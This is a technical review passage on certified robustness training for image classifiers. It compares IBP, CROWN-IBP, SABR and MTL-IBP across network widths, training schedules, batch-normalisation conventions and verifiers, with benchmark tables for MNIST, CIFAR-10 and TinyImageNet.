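Mao, Müller and colleagues also explain why networks for IBP training should be wide but not very deep. They define tightness as the width of the smallest interval containing a network's true outputs, divided by the width of the IBP interval. In the two-input example, h₁ + h₂ ranges over [0, 2] and IBP gives [0, 4], so the tightness is 0.5.

Before training, the weights are random. In a two-layer linear network with d hidden neurons, positive and negative terms partly cancel, so the true interval grows only with √d. IBP adds up absolute values, so its interval grows with d. The tightness is roughly

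τ ≈ √(π / 2d)

which is 0.056 for d = 500. Every further pair of layers multiplies the limit on tightness by another such factor. With six layers of that width, tightness is at most about 0.0002. Doubling the width costs only a factor of √2.

IBP training has to constrain the weights to make the bounds tight again, and a deeper network needs stronger constraints. The team trained networks with 3 to 13 layers on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. The share of training images that IBP could certify peaked at seven layers and then fell. When they varied the width of CNN7 from half to 16 times the standard, the share kept rising, but by smaller and smaller amounts. Both experiments measure how well the network fits its training images, not how well it does on new ones.

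Narrow layers can also enlarge the boxes around inputs. Suppose that images with very many pixels vary in only 100 directions, and that a linear network compresses them to 100 neurons and then reconstructs them exactly. If those directions are randomly oriented, the theory predicts that the box's radius grows by a factor of about 8 with the best possible box and about 64 with IBP.

The test-set results for wider versions of CNN7 are less dramatic:

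| Dataset and radius | Method | Standard width | Wider network | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, 0.1 | IBP | 98.10 | 98.23 (4×) | +0.13 |
| MNIST, 0.1 | SABR | 98.20 | 98.32 (4×) | +0.12 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | IBP | 93.26 | 93.35 (4×) | +0.09 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | SABR | 93.38 | 93.85 (4×) | +0.47 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP | 55.85 | 56.18 (2×) | +0.33 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP-R | 60.87 | 62.03 (2×) | +1.16 |
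| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | SABR | 62.84 | 63.28 (2×) | +0.44 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP | 34.17 | 33.98 (2×) | −0.19 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | SABR | 34.12 | 34.95 (2×) | +0.83 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | IBP | 19.46 | 19.92 (2×) | +0.46 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | SABR | 21.21 | 21.36 (2×) | +0.15 |

The paper states that extra width improves certified accuracy in all settings, but IBP at 8/255 is an exception. Most of the gains are below half a percentage point, but the gaps between competing methods are often just as small. The benefit also differs between methods. At 8/255, IBP and SABR are level at standard width, but SABR leads by almost a point at double width.

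Kaulen and colleagues tested the effect of architecture again on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, this time searching for each network's best trade-offs between natural and certified accuracy. They added four networks to the standard CNN7: a narrow version with half as many filters, a wide version with twice as many, the shallower CNN5 and the deeper CNN9. They combined the results of all five networks into one Pareto front for each training method.

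The wide CNN7 did very well across the whole range, but other networks also reached the fronts. Standard CNN7 networks made up more than half of SABR's front, mostly where certified accuracy was high, along with three points on MTL-IBP's front and one on IBP's. One CNN5 network was on MTL-IBP's front and another was on CROWN-IBP's. The best network therefore depends partly on the method and on which accuracy matters more.

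The team calls this experiment preliminary because verification stopped after 300 seconds per image, which may favour small networks. Verification for MTL-IBP averaged 14.0 seconds per image on the wide CNN7 and 9.3 on CNN5, so at most 4.7% and 3.1% of images, respectively, can have used the full 300 seconds. With that many possible timeouts, a longer limit could still change the ranking. Wider networks also take longer to train. The search for MTL-IBP took 409 hours with the wide CNN7, 237 with the standard one and 114 with CNN5.

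### Which benchmarks still separate methods

The *CTBENCH* results show how far the best certified training method leads plain IBP on each benchmark. The last column gives the best adversarial accuracy of an adversarially trained CNN7, as a rough guide to how much room is left:

| Dataset and radius | IBP, certified | Best method, certified | Lead | Adversarial training, adversarial accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
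| MNIST, 0.1 | 98.26 | 98.52 (TAPS) | 0.26 | 98.97 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 93.80 | 93.95 (TAPS) | 0.15 | 95.02 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 55.99 | 64.41 (MTL-IBP) | 8.42 | 72.42 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 35.28 | 35.41 (MTL-IBP) | 0.13 | 42.48 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 19.82 | 27.73 (MTL-IBP) | 7.91 | 33.16 |

MNIST seems to leave little room for improvement. At a perturbation radius of 0.3, Kaulen and colleagues reached 94.00% certified accuracy with IBP, compared with 93.73% for MTL-IBP and 93.55% for SABR. They conclude that IBP-based training has probably hit a performance barrier in this setting, and they urge caution about small reported advances. A better verifier would not help much either, because attacks already succeed against the *CTBENCH* IBP network often enough to cap its certified accuracy at 94.30%.

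The remaining failures are also largely on the same images. Mao and colleagues found that all six certified training methods certified 9,180 of the 10,000 test images at 0.3 and that none certified 452, so the methods differed on only 368. Changing the network does not help much with the hard images. With IBP training, CNN7 left 620 images uncertified and CNN5 left 771, and 526 images were uncertified with both.

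The lead is equally small on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, but there may well be room for improvement that nobody has managed to use, because adversarial training's adversarial accuracy is about 7 points higher than the best method's certified accuracy. The six methods also give different results on 2,526 images, far more than on MNIST, even though most of the methods certify nearly the same number. Kaulen and colleagues say progress at large radii has stalled and recommend that researchers concentrate on those radii.

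CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and TinyImageNet, the two photograph benchmarks with small radii, still separate new methods from IBP, but they differ in how well they separate the new methods from each other. In *CTBENCH*, MTL-IBP leads SABR in certified accuracy by 0.80 points on CIFAR-10 and by 6.77 points on TinyImageNet. In the best results that Kaulen and colleagues list after their wider search, the leads are 0.10 and 1.81 points. The TinyImageNet lead shrank mainly because SABR rose from 20.96% to 28.86%, so a large lead there may reflect how thoroughly each method was tuned. A thorough search on TinyImageNet takes about 1,500 hours for a method such as SABR.

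## Training schedules and implementation details

Results for a single method vary a lot even when the dataset, radius and type of bound stay the same. For IBP networks trained without attacks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, published certified accuracy ranges from 26.48% to 35.35%. Much of this variation comes from how fast the radius grows during training, how the weights are initialised, and how the network normalises activations.

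### A training run, phase by phase

Warm-up trains on the ordinary loss alone, usually for zero or one epochs. During ramp-up, the perturbation radius rises from zero to its final value. Training then continues at the full radius. The learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, stays constant until well into this last phase and then drops twice.

Early papers raised the radius linearly. Most newer papers use a smoothed ramp, which is exponential for the first quarter of the ramp-up epochs and linear after that. Shi and colleagues trained for 160 epochs on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with one epoch of warm-up, 80 of ramp-up and 79 at the full radius. The table shows this schedule. Its smoothed radii are calculated assuming that the exponential part starts at 0.1% of the final radius and joins the linear part without a kink. Other constants would give somewhat different values.

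| End of epoch | Phase | Smoothed radius | Linear radius | Learning rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | warm-up | 0 | 0 | 0.0005 |
| 11 | ramp-up | 0.07/255 | 1/255 | 0.0005 |
| 21 | ramp-up | 0.58/255 | 2/255 | 0.0005 |
| 41 | ramp-up | 3.1/255 | 4/255 | 0.0005 |
| 61 | ramp-up | 5.5/255 | 6/255 | 0.0005 |
| 81 | ramp-up ends | 8/255 | 8/255 | 0.0005 |
| 120 | full radius | 8/255 | 8/255 | 0.0005 |
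| 140 | full radius | 8/255 | 8/255 | 0.0001 |
| 160 | full radius | 8/255 | 8/255 | 0.00002 |

The two ramps differ most at the start. After a quarter of the ramp-up, the smoothed radius is less than a third of the linear one.

### Why interval bounds explode

IBP intervals widen from layer to layer because the absolute values of the weights add up. Shi and colleagues measure this growth with the difference gain, the average interval width after one layer divided by the average width after the previous layer. For freshly drawn weights it equals

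gain = (n/2) · E|w|

where n is the number of inputs to each neuron and E|w| is the average absolute weight. The factor of one half is there because a ReLU removes half the width on average.

Xavier initialisation, a common default for drawing the starting weights, gives a gain of about √n/4. In CNN7, the gain is 6.0 for the second and third layers, 8.5 for the fourth and fifth, and 45 for the large linear layer. Therefore, without batch normalisation, intervals become about 117,000 times wider between the first layer and the sixth.

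At the full radius, the worst-case logits of such a network barely depend on the image. Training can lower the loss quickly by switching neurons off. If a neuron's upper bound before the ReLU is zero or less, its output interval is exactly [0, 0] and adds no width. But the neuron then carries no information about that image, and because it passes no gradient, it may never become active again. Shi and colleagues report that training without a long ramp-up easily diverges or gets stuck in a degenerate solution, and that shorter ramps leave more neurons inactive.

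A small radius keeps the intervals narrow despite the large gain, so the network can first learn to classify and then gradually tighten its bounds. Shi and colleagues describe the long ramp-up as a computationally intensive way to find better starting weights for training at the full radius.

Their substitute takes less computation. It draws each weight from a normal distribution with standard deviation √(2π)/n, which makes the gain exactly 1. They also add two penalties during ramp-up, one on growing intervals and one on an imbalance between active and inactive neurons. Both fade to zero as the radius reaches its final value. The new starting weights matter less once the network has batch normalisation, which rescales every layer. In the first epoch, the logarithm of the total interval growth was 16.29 without the new weights and 11.56 with them, but by the fourth epoch the values were 11.90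 and 11.24.

Mao and colleagues found that on MNIST at a perturbation radius of 0.1, TAPS and MTL-IBP deactivate more neurons than IBP but still reach higher natural and certified accuracy, so more inactive neurons do not always mean a worse network. At a radius of 0.3, the same two methods keep more neurons active than IBP.

### From 3,200 epochs to 160

Mirman and colleagues trained with interval bounds before Gowal and colleagues did, so the bounds themselves cannot explain the progress Gowal's team made in 2018. Gowal's team used cross-entropy loss, merged the last linear layer into the margin calculation to tighten the bound, and increased the perturbation radius slowly. When they tested these choices separately, cross-entropy improved certified accuracy on every dataset, merging the layer gave a small but consistent gain, and increasing the radius slowly was necessary. They trained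 for 100 epochs on MNIST and 3,200 on CIFAR-10.

The CIFAR-10 result at 8/255 was hard to reproduce from the paper because it depended on an extra PGD loss, which Zhang and colleagues learned about from Gowal's team. Without that loss, certified accuracy is 5.08 points lower, and using a much stronger verifier than interval bounds recovers only 0.61 points. The paper is also unclear about the training radius, but this may matter less, since Shi and colleagues later found that training at 1.1 times the test radius made little difference.

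Zhang and colleagues also trained CROWN-IBP for 3,200 epochs on CIFAR-10, so a longer schedule does not explain its lead over IBP. Its final loss does not explain the lead either, because at 8/255 the method uses tighter bounds only during ramp-up and ends on plain interval bounds, as IBP does. Most of the gain over IBP without the PGD loss therefore seems to come from steadier training, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the tighter bounds. They also compared verified error across schedule lengths, using eight medium-sized networks on each of MNIST and CIFAR-10. This is a better test than using a single network, which might suit one schedule.

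Shi and colleagues then reran both older methods on short schedules, with batch normalisation after every layer except the last. The table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, computed with interval bounds. The rerun results are averages of five runs.

| Method | Epochs | Certified accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| IBP with extra PGD loss, literature result | 3,200 | 31.56 |
| CROWN-IBP, literature result | 3,200 | 33.06 |
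| CROWN-IBP with loss fusion, literature result | 2,000 | 33.38 |
| IBP, rerun | 70 | 30.12 |
| IBP, rerun | 160 | 32.99 |
| CROWN-IBP with loss fusion, rerun | 70 | 28.71 |
| CROWN-IBP with loss fusion, rerun | 160 | 30.33 |
| IBP with new initialisation and penalties | 70 | 31.19 |
| IBP with new initialisation and penalties | 160 | 34.42 |

Extending the schedule from 70 to 160 epochs raised the certified accuracy of ordinary IBP by 2.87 points. At 160 epochs, the new initialisation and penalties added another 1.43 points. Comparing the new method at 160 epochs with ordinary IBP at 70 would therefore show a gain of 4.30 points, two thirds of it from longer training.

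CROWN-IBP leads IBP in the literature results but trails it by 2.66 points after 160 epochs. Loss fusion, a shortcut that bounds the loss directly instead of bounding each class, accounts for much of this gap. Without loss fusion, CROWN-IBP certified 33.07% on the same schedule, about the same as IBP.

Batch normalisation made a larger difference than the new initialisation and penalties. At 160 epochs, IBP reached a certified accuracy of 30.57% without batch normalisation, 30.79% with it after the convolutions only, and 32.99% with it after the hidden linear layer as well. Adding only the new initialisation to this last version lowered accuracy slightly to 32.37%, while adding only the penalties raised it to 33.66% and adding both raised it to 34.42%. The certified loss was the same throughout, so the full 3.85-point gain came from changes that make training steadier or alter the network.

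The shorter schedule also needed far less compute. Shi and colleagues estimate that their 160-epoch run takes 2.6 hours on one GPU, compared with 45 GPU-hours for 3,200 epochs of IBP and 101 for CROWN-IBP.

A rerun that gives every method the same short schedule can underestimate the ones that learn slowly. Shi and colleagues tested a network built from a different kind of neuron, whose developers had reported 35.10% certified accuracy after 800 epochs. With the schedule shortened proportionally to 160 epochs, Shi and colleagues got 31.56%.

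The number of weight updates per epoch also depends on batch size. One epoch on CIFAR-10 takes 391 updates with a batch size of 128, but only 98 with 512. Shi and colleagues used 128, as did Mao and colleagues. Kaulen and colleagues used 512 to make better use of modern GPUs, although their preliminary experiments suggested that large batches hurt certified training. Their 160-epoch runs therefore make about as many updates as 40 epochs with a batch size of 128. Gowal and colleagues also mention large batches, so their 3,200 epochs may not involve 20 times as many updates as a 160-epoch run.

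### κ and the ordinary loss

In the original IBP loss, κ is the weight on the ordinary loss and 1 − κ the weight on the certified loss. Gowal and colleagues lowered κ from 1 to 1/2, so even at the end half of the weight was on classifying unperturbed images. (Kaulen and colleagues describe the same schedule as ending at 0.)

Later work mostly dropped this. Shi and colleagues train on the certified loss plus their temporary penalties, which amounts to κ = 0 once ramp-up begins. Mao and colleagues allowed a constant weight of up to 0.3 on the ordinary loss, and were surprised that it could substantially improve both standard and certified accuracy at small radii. After tuning, they used a nonzero weight for SABR and MTL-IBP on some benchmarks, but set it to zero for IBP and CROWN-IBP on all of them.

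Kaulen and colleagues let their search choose any starting and final values between 0 and 1, provided that κ did not rise. κ turned out to be one of the most influential settings for IBP and CROWN-IBP on every benchmark, and they conclude that dropping the transition was a mistake. Three of the IBP networks they found for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 show what it does:

| Natural accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy (%) | κ at start of ramp-up | κ at end |
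| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 75.26 | 54.29 | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| 71.40 | 55.54 | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| 69.18 | 55.99 | 0.26 | 0.18 |

(Anyone reusing the published settings should be careful here. Several of them list a final κ above the starting one, which the search did not allow. The listed number appears to be the factor by which κ shrinks, and the last column applies it.)

A larger κ goes with higher natural accuracy and fewer certified images. The last network certifies exactly as many images as the IBP network in *CTBENCH*, which used κ = 0, and its natural accuracy is 1.69 points higher. Leaving out κ may therefore not have lowered certified accuracy at this radius.

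The results support keeping some ordinary loss in the mixture more clearly than changing its weight over time. In the first row, κ hardly changes. Kaulen and colleagues measured each setting's importance by how much of the variation in predicted performance it explains, which is different from removing the transition, retuning everything else and training again. Their networks also differ from earlier ones in optimiser, learning rate and training radius, any of which could account for part of the improvement.

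### β and the switch to interval bounds

CROWN-IBP has a second transition, from training only on the tighter CROWN-IBP bounds (β = 1) to training on plain interval bounds (β = 0). Shi and colleagues set β = 1 − ε/ε_final, so that it fell as the radius ε grew.

The best final value of β depends on the radius. For CIFAR-10, Kaulen and colleagues list final values between 0.87 and 1 at 2/255, but no higher than 0.06 at 8/255. For TinyImageNet, the values range from 0.63 to 0.75. Zhang and colleagues had earlier kept β at 1 throughout for one of their settings.

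Loss fusion complicates the choice of a final β for CROWN-IBP. In experiments by Shi and colleagues at 2/255, CROWN-IBP with fusion certified 51.72% of images when β fell to 0 and 39.56% when it stayed at 1. Without fusion, keeping β at 1 gave 56.39%. A result labeled only "CROWN-IBP" is therefore ambiguous, since these variants differ by as much as about 17 points.

According to Kaulen and colleagues, *CTBENCH* fixed β at 1. This may explain why its CROWN-IBP network certifies only 32.59% at 8/255, below the literature result of 33.38% and well below IBP's 35.28%. Kaulen and colleagues let β fall to zero and reached 34.78%. They say that Shi and colleagues also dropped the β transition, but Shi's paper describes the transition as part of the CROWN-IBP baseline.

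### How long to warm up and ramp up

*CTBENCH* gives every method the same schedule on a given benchmark. Kaulen and colleagues instead searched over zero to five warm-up epochs and over ramp-ups from 10 epochs to three quarters of the run. For each method they list two or three settings, taken from the ends and usually also the middle of its Pareto front. The table shows the range of ramp-up lengths in those settings, in epochs:

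| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All methods in *CTBENCH* | 80 of 160 | 120 of 240 | 80 of 160 |
| IBP | 67–89 of 160 | 129–163 of 260 | 51–80 of 160 |
| CROWN-IBP | 54–74 of 160 | 111–162 of 260 | 59–65 of 160 |
| SABR | 104–108 of 160 | 102–147 of 260 | 25–44 of 160 |
| MTL-IBP | 74–83 of 160 | 111–160 of 260 | 86–87 of 160 |

The best ramp-up length differs most clearly between benchmarks for SABR. It did best on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 when ramp-up took about two thirds of the run, but on TinyImageNet a quarter or less was typical. A common schedule that ramps up for half the run is therefore too short for SABR on CIFAR-10 and too long on TinyImageNet. For MTL-IBP, half is about right on both benchmarks.

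Kaulen and colleagues also report that IBP benefits from longer warm-up and ramp-up than earlier work used. The listed ramp-up lengths support this at 8/255. At 2/255, some are shorter and some are longer than the 80 epochs in *CTBENCH*. On TinyImageNet, none is longer than 80 epochs, but all are longer than the 10 or 20 that Shi and colleagues used there.

Earlier papers used at most one epoch of warm-up. For MTL-IBP at 2/255, the search selected four or five epochs, and Kaulen and colleagues attribute part of the method's improvement in that setting to the longer warm-up. The search also selected five epochs on TinyImageNet. Five was the upper limit of the search, so the best value may be higher. At 8/255, two of the three listed MTL-IBP settings have no warm-up.

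These lengths are hard to transfer to another training setup. Because of the larger batches, SABR's 104-epoch ramp-up has only as many weight updates as 26 epochs in *CTBENCH*. Changing the ramp-up also changes how long the penalties of Shi and colleagues stay active. Kaulen and colleagues trained each setting only once during the search, so some of the differences between neighbouring settings are due to chance.

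### Two faults in batch normalisation

Batch normalisation subtracts a mean from each neuron's value and divides the result by a standard deviation. In ordinary training, both usually come from the current batch of images. Each step of certified training passes the unperturbed images, the attack points and the interval bounds through the network, and a programmer has to decide which statistics to use for each. Mao and colleagues found two faults in existing code.

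The first arises with gradient accumulation, a way of training with batches too large for the GPU's memory. The program splits the batch into parts, computes a gradient for each and updates the weights once at the end. For most layers this gives the same result as processing the whole batch at once, but batch normalisation gives a different result if it computes its statistics separately for each part.

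When a program splits a batch to fit in GPU memory, batch normalization can change the certified loss. For example, a neuron might have the values 1, 3, 7 and 9 on four images. Over the full batch, the mean is 5 and the standard deviation is 3.16, so the value 3 becomes −0.63 and the ReLU sets it to zero. If the program splits the batch into (1, 3) and (7, 9), the first part has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, so the same value becomes +1 and the neuron is active. An interval around that value with a half-width of 0.5 shrinks to 0.16 with the full batch but stays at 0.5 with the split one.

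The second fault is that the statistics can change within a training step. Some programs ran the PGD attack and computed the robust loss with running averages from earlier batches, but computed the ordinary loss with statistics from the current batch. If the running mean in the example is 2.5, the value 3 becomes positive after normalization for the attack but negative for the ordinary loss. The two losses then belong to slightly different networks, so adding them makes little sense. Mao and colleagues say this prevented earlier code from mixing the two losses, so earlier papers fixed the weight on the robust loss at 1.

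To fix this, they compute the statistics once per step from all the unperturbed images in the full batch, and use them for the attack, the bounds and both losses. This requires an additional forward pass, which takes little computation compared with the rest of the step. For testing, they replace the running averages, which lag behind the changing weights, with statistics over the whole population of images.

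It is unclear how much the faults had distorted earlier results. Mao and colleagues argue that nobody can fully separate the effect of the fix from that of the tuning, because the fix makes new settings possible. In their one example, IBP on MNIST at 0.3, certified accuracy is 93.10% in the literature, 93.18% with the same settings in their code, and 93.80% after tuning. The code accounts for only 0.08 points of the 0.70-point gain, but IBP is the method least exposed to the second fault, since it runs no attack.

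A second comparison suggests the opposite. On a five-layer network, the *CTBENCH* code reached 92.88% certified accuracy with IBP, compared with 81.81% for the code of De Palma and colleagues. The difference was 1.75 points for SABR and 1.04 for MTL-IBP. Mao and colleagues used settings tuned for CNN7 to reduce the influence of tuning, but they label the rows of their results table "code and hyperparameters", so the settings may have differed too. The 11-point gap for IBP, the simplest method, looks more like the result of poor settings than of a batch-normalisation fault.

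### Different conventions in different papers

Even correct implementations follow different rules. Kaulen and colleagues list three:

- Shi and colleagues, and the developers of SABR, take the statistics from unperturbed images only.
- De Palma and colleagues use statistics from adversarial images for the interval bounds, and from both kinds of image at test time.
- Mao and colleagues use unperturbed images for everything during training, and population statistics at test time.

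When a paper compares its own MTL-IBP result with a copied SABR result, the two networks may differ in this convention as well as in their loss. Kaulen and colleagues also used different conventions for different methods, following De Palma's rule for SABR and MTL-IBP and Shi's rule for IBP and CROWN-IBP. They noted that nobody yet knows whether the choice has a decisive effect. In principle, a simple test would be to train one method several times under each rule, with otherwise identical settings.

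Other details can favour one method over another. Mao and colleagues average the weights from different points in training for methods such as MTL-IBP, whose loss gives no good criterion for choosing the best point. The penalty on large weights also affects certified accuracy, which for IBP at 2/255 was 55.45% without the penalty, 55.99% with a coefficient of 10⁻⁶ and 54.11% with a coefficient of 5 × 10⁻⁶.

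To check that their library was not the source of their improvements, Kaulen and colleagues used it to retrain published settings and certified the networks with a fast incomplete verifier. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, IBP scored 0.36 points above the literature result and MTL-IBP 1.26 below. At 8/255, IBP scored 1.34 points below and MTL-IBP 2.31 below. They call these differences negligible, and the mostly lower scores are reassuring for their purpose, since a library that tends to produce lower scores cannot explain the improvements. But 2.31 points is many times the 0.13 that separates MTL-IBP from IBP at 8/255 in *CTBENCH*.

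## How the verifier and its time limit change certified accuracy

A trained network's certified accuracy depends on the verifier used to measure it. Mao and colleagues certified the same MTL-IBP network with three verifiers of increasing strength and got certified accuracies of 0.62%, 23.31% and 64.41%. The weights and test images were the same, so the differences come entirely from how thoroughly each verifier searched for proofs.

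### Bound propagation, then branch and bound

Verifiers for these networks start with bound propagation, which includes IBP and CROWN-IBP. CROWN is tighter than both because it also uses linear bounds for the hidden neurons, and α-CROWN adjusts the slopes of those bounds by gradient ascent. All four methods are incomplete, so a negative bound leaves the image undecided.

A complete verifier continues with branch and bound. It picks a neuron that can switch state inside the perturbation ball and treats the active and inactive cases as separate problems. Within each case that ReLU is linear and needs no approximation, so the bounds get tighter. The verifier closes a case once its bound is positive and otherwise splits it on another neuron. It stops when it has closed every case, found a misclassified image, or run out of time.

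The two-input network from the first section shows the steps. Its margin is m = 3 − h₁ − h₂, and at radius 1 the lower bound is −1 with intervals and 0 with CROWN-IBP. Neither is positive, so the verifier splits on h₁:

- If h₁ is inactive, it equals 0. Since h₂ is at most 2, m is at least 1 and the case is closed.
- If h₁ is active, it equals x₁ + x₂. The line above h₂ is (x₁ − x₂ + 2)/2, so h₁ + h₂ is at most 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1, which can reach 3. The bound on m is still 0, and the verifier splits on h₂:
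  - If h₂ is inactive, m = 3 − x₁ − x₂, which is at least 1.
  - If h₂ is active, m = 3 − 2x₁, which is also at least 1.

The three closed cases prove that the network is robust at this input. At radius 1.6, the last case would instead give m = −0.2 at x₁ = 1.6, and the verifier would return that point as a counterexample.

Splitting every neuron is impractical in a real network. In the MTL-IBP network, about 3,500 neurons or more can switch state inside a typical ball, so a proof succeeds only if the bounds turn positive after relatively few splits. Verifier developers therefore put much of their effort into tightening the bounds. MN-BaB, the complete verifier in *CTBENCH*, adds constraints that link several neurons. In the example, the constraint h₁ + h₂ ≤ 2 would certify the input without any split. The verifier α,β-CROWN includes the split decisions in the bound calculation and runs many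 cases at once on a GPU.

### A lower bound that depends on the hardware

If the verifier times out on an image, that image counts as uncertified, just like an image with a known counterexample. Certified accuracy is therefore a lower bound on the share of robust images, and a better verifier, a longer time limit or a faster computer can raise it without changing the network.

Most papers state the limit in seconds, but how much work a verifier does in a second depends on the hardware. Mao et al. and Kaulen et al. both allowed 1,000 seconds per image on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, but Mao et al. used an Nvidia L4 GPU and Kaulen et al. used an H100, which is much faster. Memory also affects speed because it limits how many cases the verifier can process together. On the H100, Kaulen et al. could fit 1,024 cases at a time for CNN7 on CIFAR-10, 512 for the wide version, and 16 on TinyImageNet.

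Matching another evaluation's time limit can also require matching its hardware. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, wanted to replicate the conditions of a verification competition but had no access to its V100 GPU. They used a quarter of an H100, which has about the same arithmetic speed, and limited the CPU to one core after finding that the competition script for α,β-CROWN used only one.

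The verifier's settings can also affect certified accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues note that α,β-CROWN needs careful tuning to give its best results, but they used its standard configuration so that the settings would not favour one training method or network over another.

### Cheap verifiers first

Running a complete verifier on every image would waste time, since faster methods can settle many of them. Mao and colleagues run IBP first, then CROWN-IBP on what remains, and MN-BaB only on images that neither could certify. The order affects the running time but not the certified accuracy, because an image counts as certified whichever method proves it robust. Many verifiers also run an attack early, since a single counterexample shows that an image cannot be certified.

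The number of images certified only at the last stage, by MN-BaB, depends on the training method. Of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images at 2/255, the two faster verification methods certify 5,457 for the IBP-trained network, and MN-BaB adds 142. For the MTL-IBP network, they certify 2,331, and MN-BaB adds 4,110.

Mao and colleagues report that certifying that MTL-IBP network took 75 hours, compared with 10 hours to train it. For TinyImageNet, they report 42 hours of training and 1.4 hours of certification. The 1.4 hours is hard to reconcile with the stated time limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The attacks failed on 76 images that the verifier did not certify, and running the verifier to the limit on each of them would have taken 21 hours. Either the verifier stopped early on most of these images or the reported time is incomplete.

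### Why the ranking reverses

The table gives the certified accuracy of six CIFAR-10 networks at 2/255 under each verifier, followed by their adversarial and natural accuracy. All figures are percentages.

| Training method | IBP | CROWN-IBP | MN-BaB | Adversarial | Natural |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IBP | 54.22 | 54.57 | 55.99 | 56.10 | 67.49 |
| CROWN-IBP | 49.92 | 54.86 | 57.11 | 57.28 | 67.60 |
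| TAPS | 28.22 | 50.14 | 61.27 | 62.62 | 74.44 |
| SABR | 12.12 | 44.79 | 63.61 | 65.56 | 77.86 |
| STAPS | 0.72 | 30.92 | 64.21 | 66.09 | 77.05 |
| MTL-IBP | 0.62 | 23.31 | 64.41 | 67.69 | 78.82 |

With interval bounds, IBP training comes first and MTL-IBP last. With MN-BaB, the order of all six methods is exactly the opposite.

The cause is how much each method relies on intervals during training. Only IBP training pushes the interval bounds over the whole ball to be nearly tight. The MTL-IBP network in the table was trained with a weight of only 0.01 on the interval loss, and SABR applied intervals to a box almost seven times narrower than the ball the verifier must handle. For these networks, interval bounds over the full ball are too loose to prove much.

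Networks trained with a small interval term are much easier to verify than adversarially trained networks, for which MN-BaB certified none of the ten images tried. The term seems to keep the network regular enough for branch and bound to finish, even though it does not make interval bounds tight.

The verifier should therefore be treated as part of the method. A user who can compute only interval bounds should train with IBP, because MTL-IBP is almost useless with those bounds at this radius. With a complete verifier and enough time, MTL-IBP has higher natural and certified accuracy than IBP.

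### Old results from weaker verifiers

This dependence makes some copied figures misleading, because a gain from a stronger verifier can look like a gain from better training. For IBP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the literature result is 52.85%, from Shi and colleagues, and Kaulen and colleagues treat it as the product of incomplete verification. *CTBENCH* reports 55.99% for its own IBP network, which is 3.14 points higher, but the same network scores 54.22% when verified with interval bounds. If the older figure also came from interval bounds, as Shi's results at 8/255 did, training accounts for 1.37 points of the gain and the stronger verifier for the other 1.77.

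A new method gets the same advantage when its score is compared with a copied baseline score from a weaker verifier. The MTL-IBP network leads the IBP network by 8.42 points when both are verified with MN-BaB, but the lead would be 10.19 points if its MN-BaB score were compared with the IBP network's interval score.

The error from using a weaker verifier is limited for networks trained with IBP. Attacks cap this IBP network's certified accuracy at 56.10%, and interval bounds already certify about 97% of that. The error can be much larger for newer methods. Kaulen and colleagues report that De Palma and colleagues' MTL-IBP network scores 63.24% with complete verification and 51.35% with incomplete verification. The incomplete result would have made MTL-IBP appear 1.50 points worse than the literature result for IBP.

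The label "incomplete" is also too vague to make two results comparable. Kaulen's team retrained a network with De Palma's settings and got 51.35% using full CROWN bounds, more than twice the 23.31% that CROWN-IBP bounds give for the *CTBENCH* network. Full CROWN bounds are tighter than CROWN-IBP bounds, and the two networks also had different training settings.

At 8/255, the choice of verifier changes certified accuracy less, but it can still change how methods rank. De Palma's MTL-IBP network scores 34.64% with incomplete verification and 35.44% with complete verification. Because the methods are also closer together at this radius, that 0.80-point difference is enough to move MTL-IBP from just below the literature result for IBP (34.97%) to just above it.

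Researchers can sometimes correct an old comparison without new training. If the original researchers released their weights, as Mao and colleagues did, anyone can run a current verifier on those weights.

### Agreement between complete verifiers

Once both sides of a comparison use a mature complete verifier, the choice between verifiers seems to matter little. Mao and colleagues compared MN-BaB with OVAL, the complete verifier that De Palma's team used. The table counts CIFAR-10 test images:

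| Radius | Both certify | Only one certifies | Neither certifies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2/255 | 6,436 | 15 | 3,549 |
| 8/255 | 3,537 | 9 | 6,454 |

Of the six networks at each radius, only the MTL-IBP network's certified accuracy fits these counts, so the test probably covered the training method that relies most on branch and bound. Using both verifiers could add at most 0.15 points at 2/255. Mao and colleagues judged this gain not worth the much longer running time and used MN-BaB alone.

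Fifteen images is a small number, but MTL-IBP leads STAPS by only 20 images at this radius. A lead that small is more reliable when the same verifier certifies both networks, as it did here.

The agreement is weaker evidence about images that neither verifier certified. Mao and colleagues point out that both verifiers rest on the same principles, so they may well fail to certify the same robust images.

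### Is 100 seconds enough?

Kaulen and colleagues tested whether their conclusions depended on the 1,000-second limit. On CIFAR-10, cutting the limit to 100 seconds preserved the final Pareto fronts. At 2/255, total verification time fell from 1,311 to 208 hours for MTL-IBP and from 1,585 to 227 hours for SABR. These are reductions by factors of 6.3 and 7.0, although they describe the saving as more than an order of magnitude. TinyImageNet needed a limit of 250 seconds to keep the fronts identical.

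The MTL-IBP total covers ten networks, or 100,000 images. The shorter limit saves at most 900 seconds per image, so a saving of 1,103 hours means at least 4,400 images, or 4.4%, were still undecided after 100 seconds. The verifier probably certified some of these later, so the shorter limit can slightly lower a network's certified accuracy even when the comparison between networks stays the same.

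Le and Cao chose a limit of five minutes because the number of instances that α,β-CROWN solved in the 2025 verification competition levelled off after about that time. This is weak support, because competition limits are short and a verifier cannot solve anything after its limit has passed. In the main track of the 2026 edition, the limits average 141 seconds per instance.

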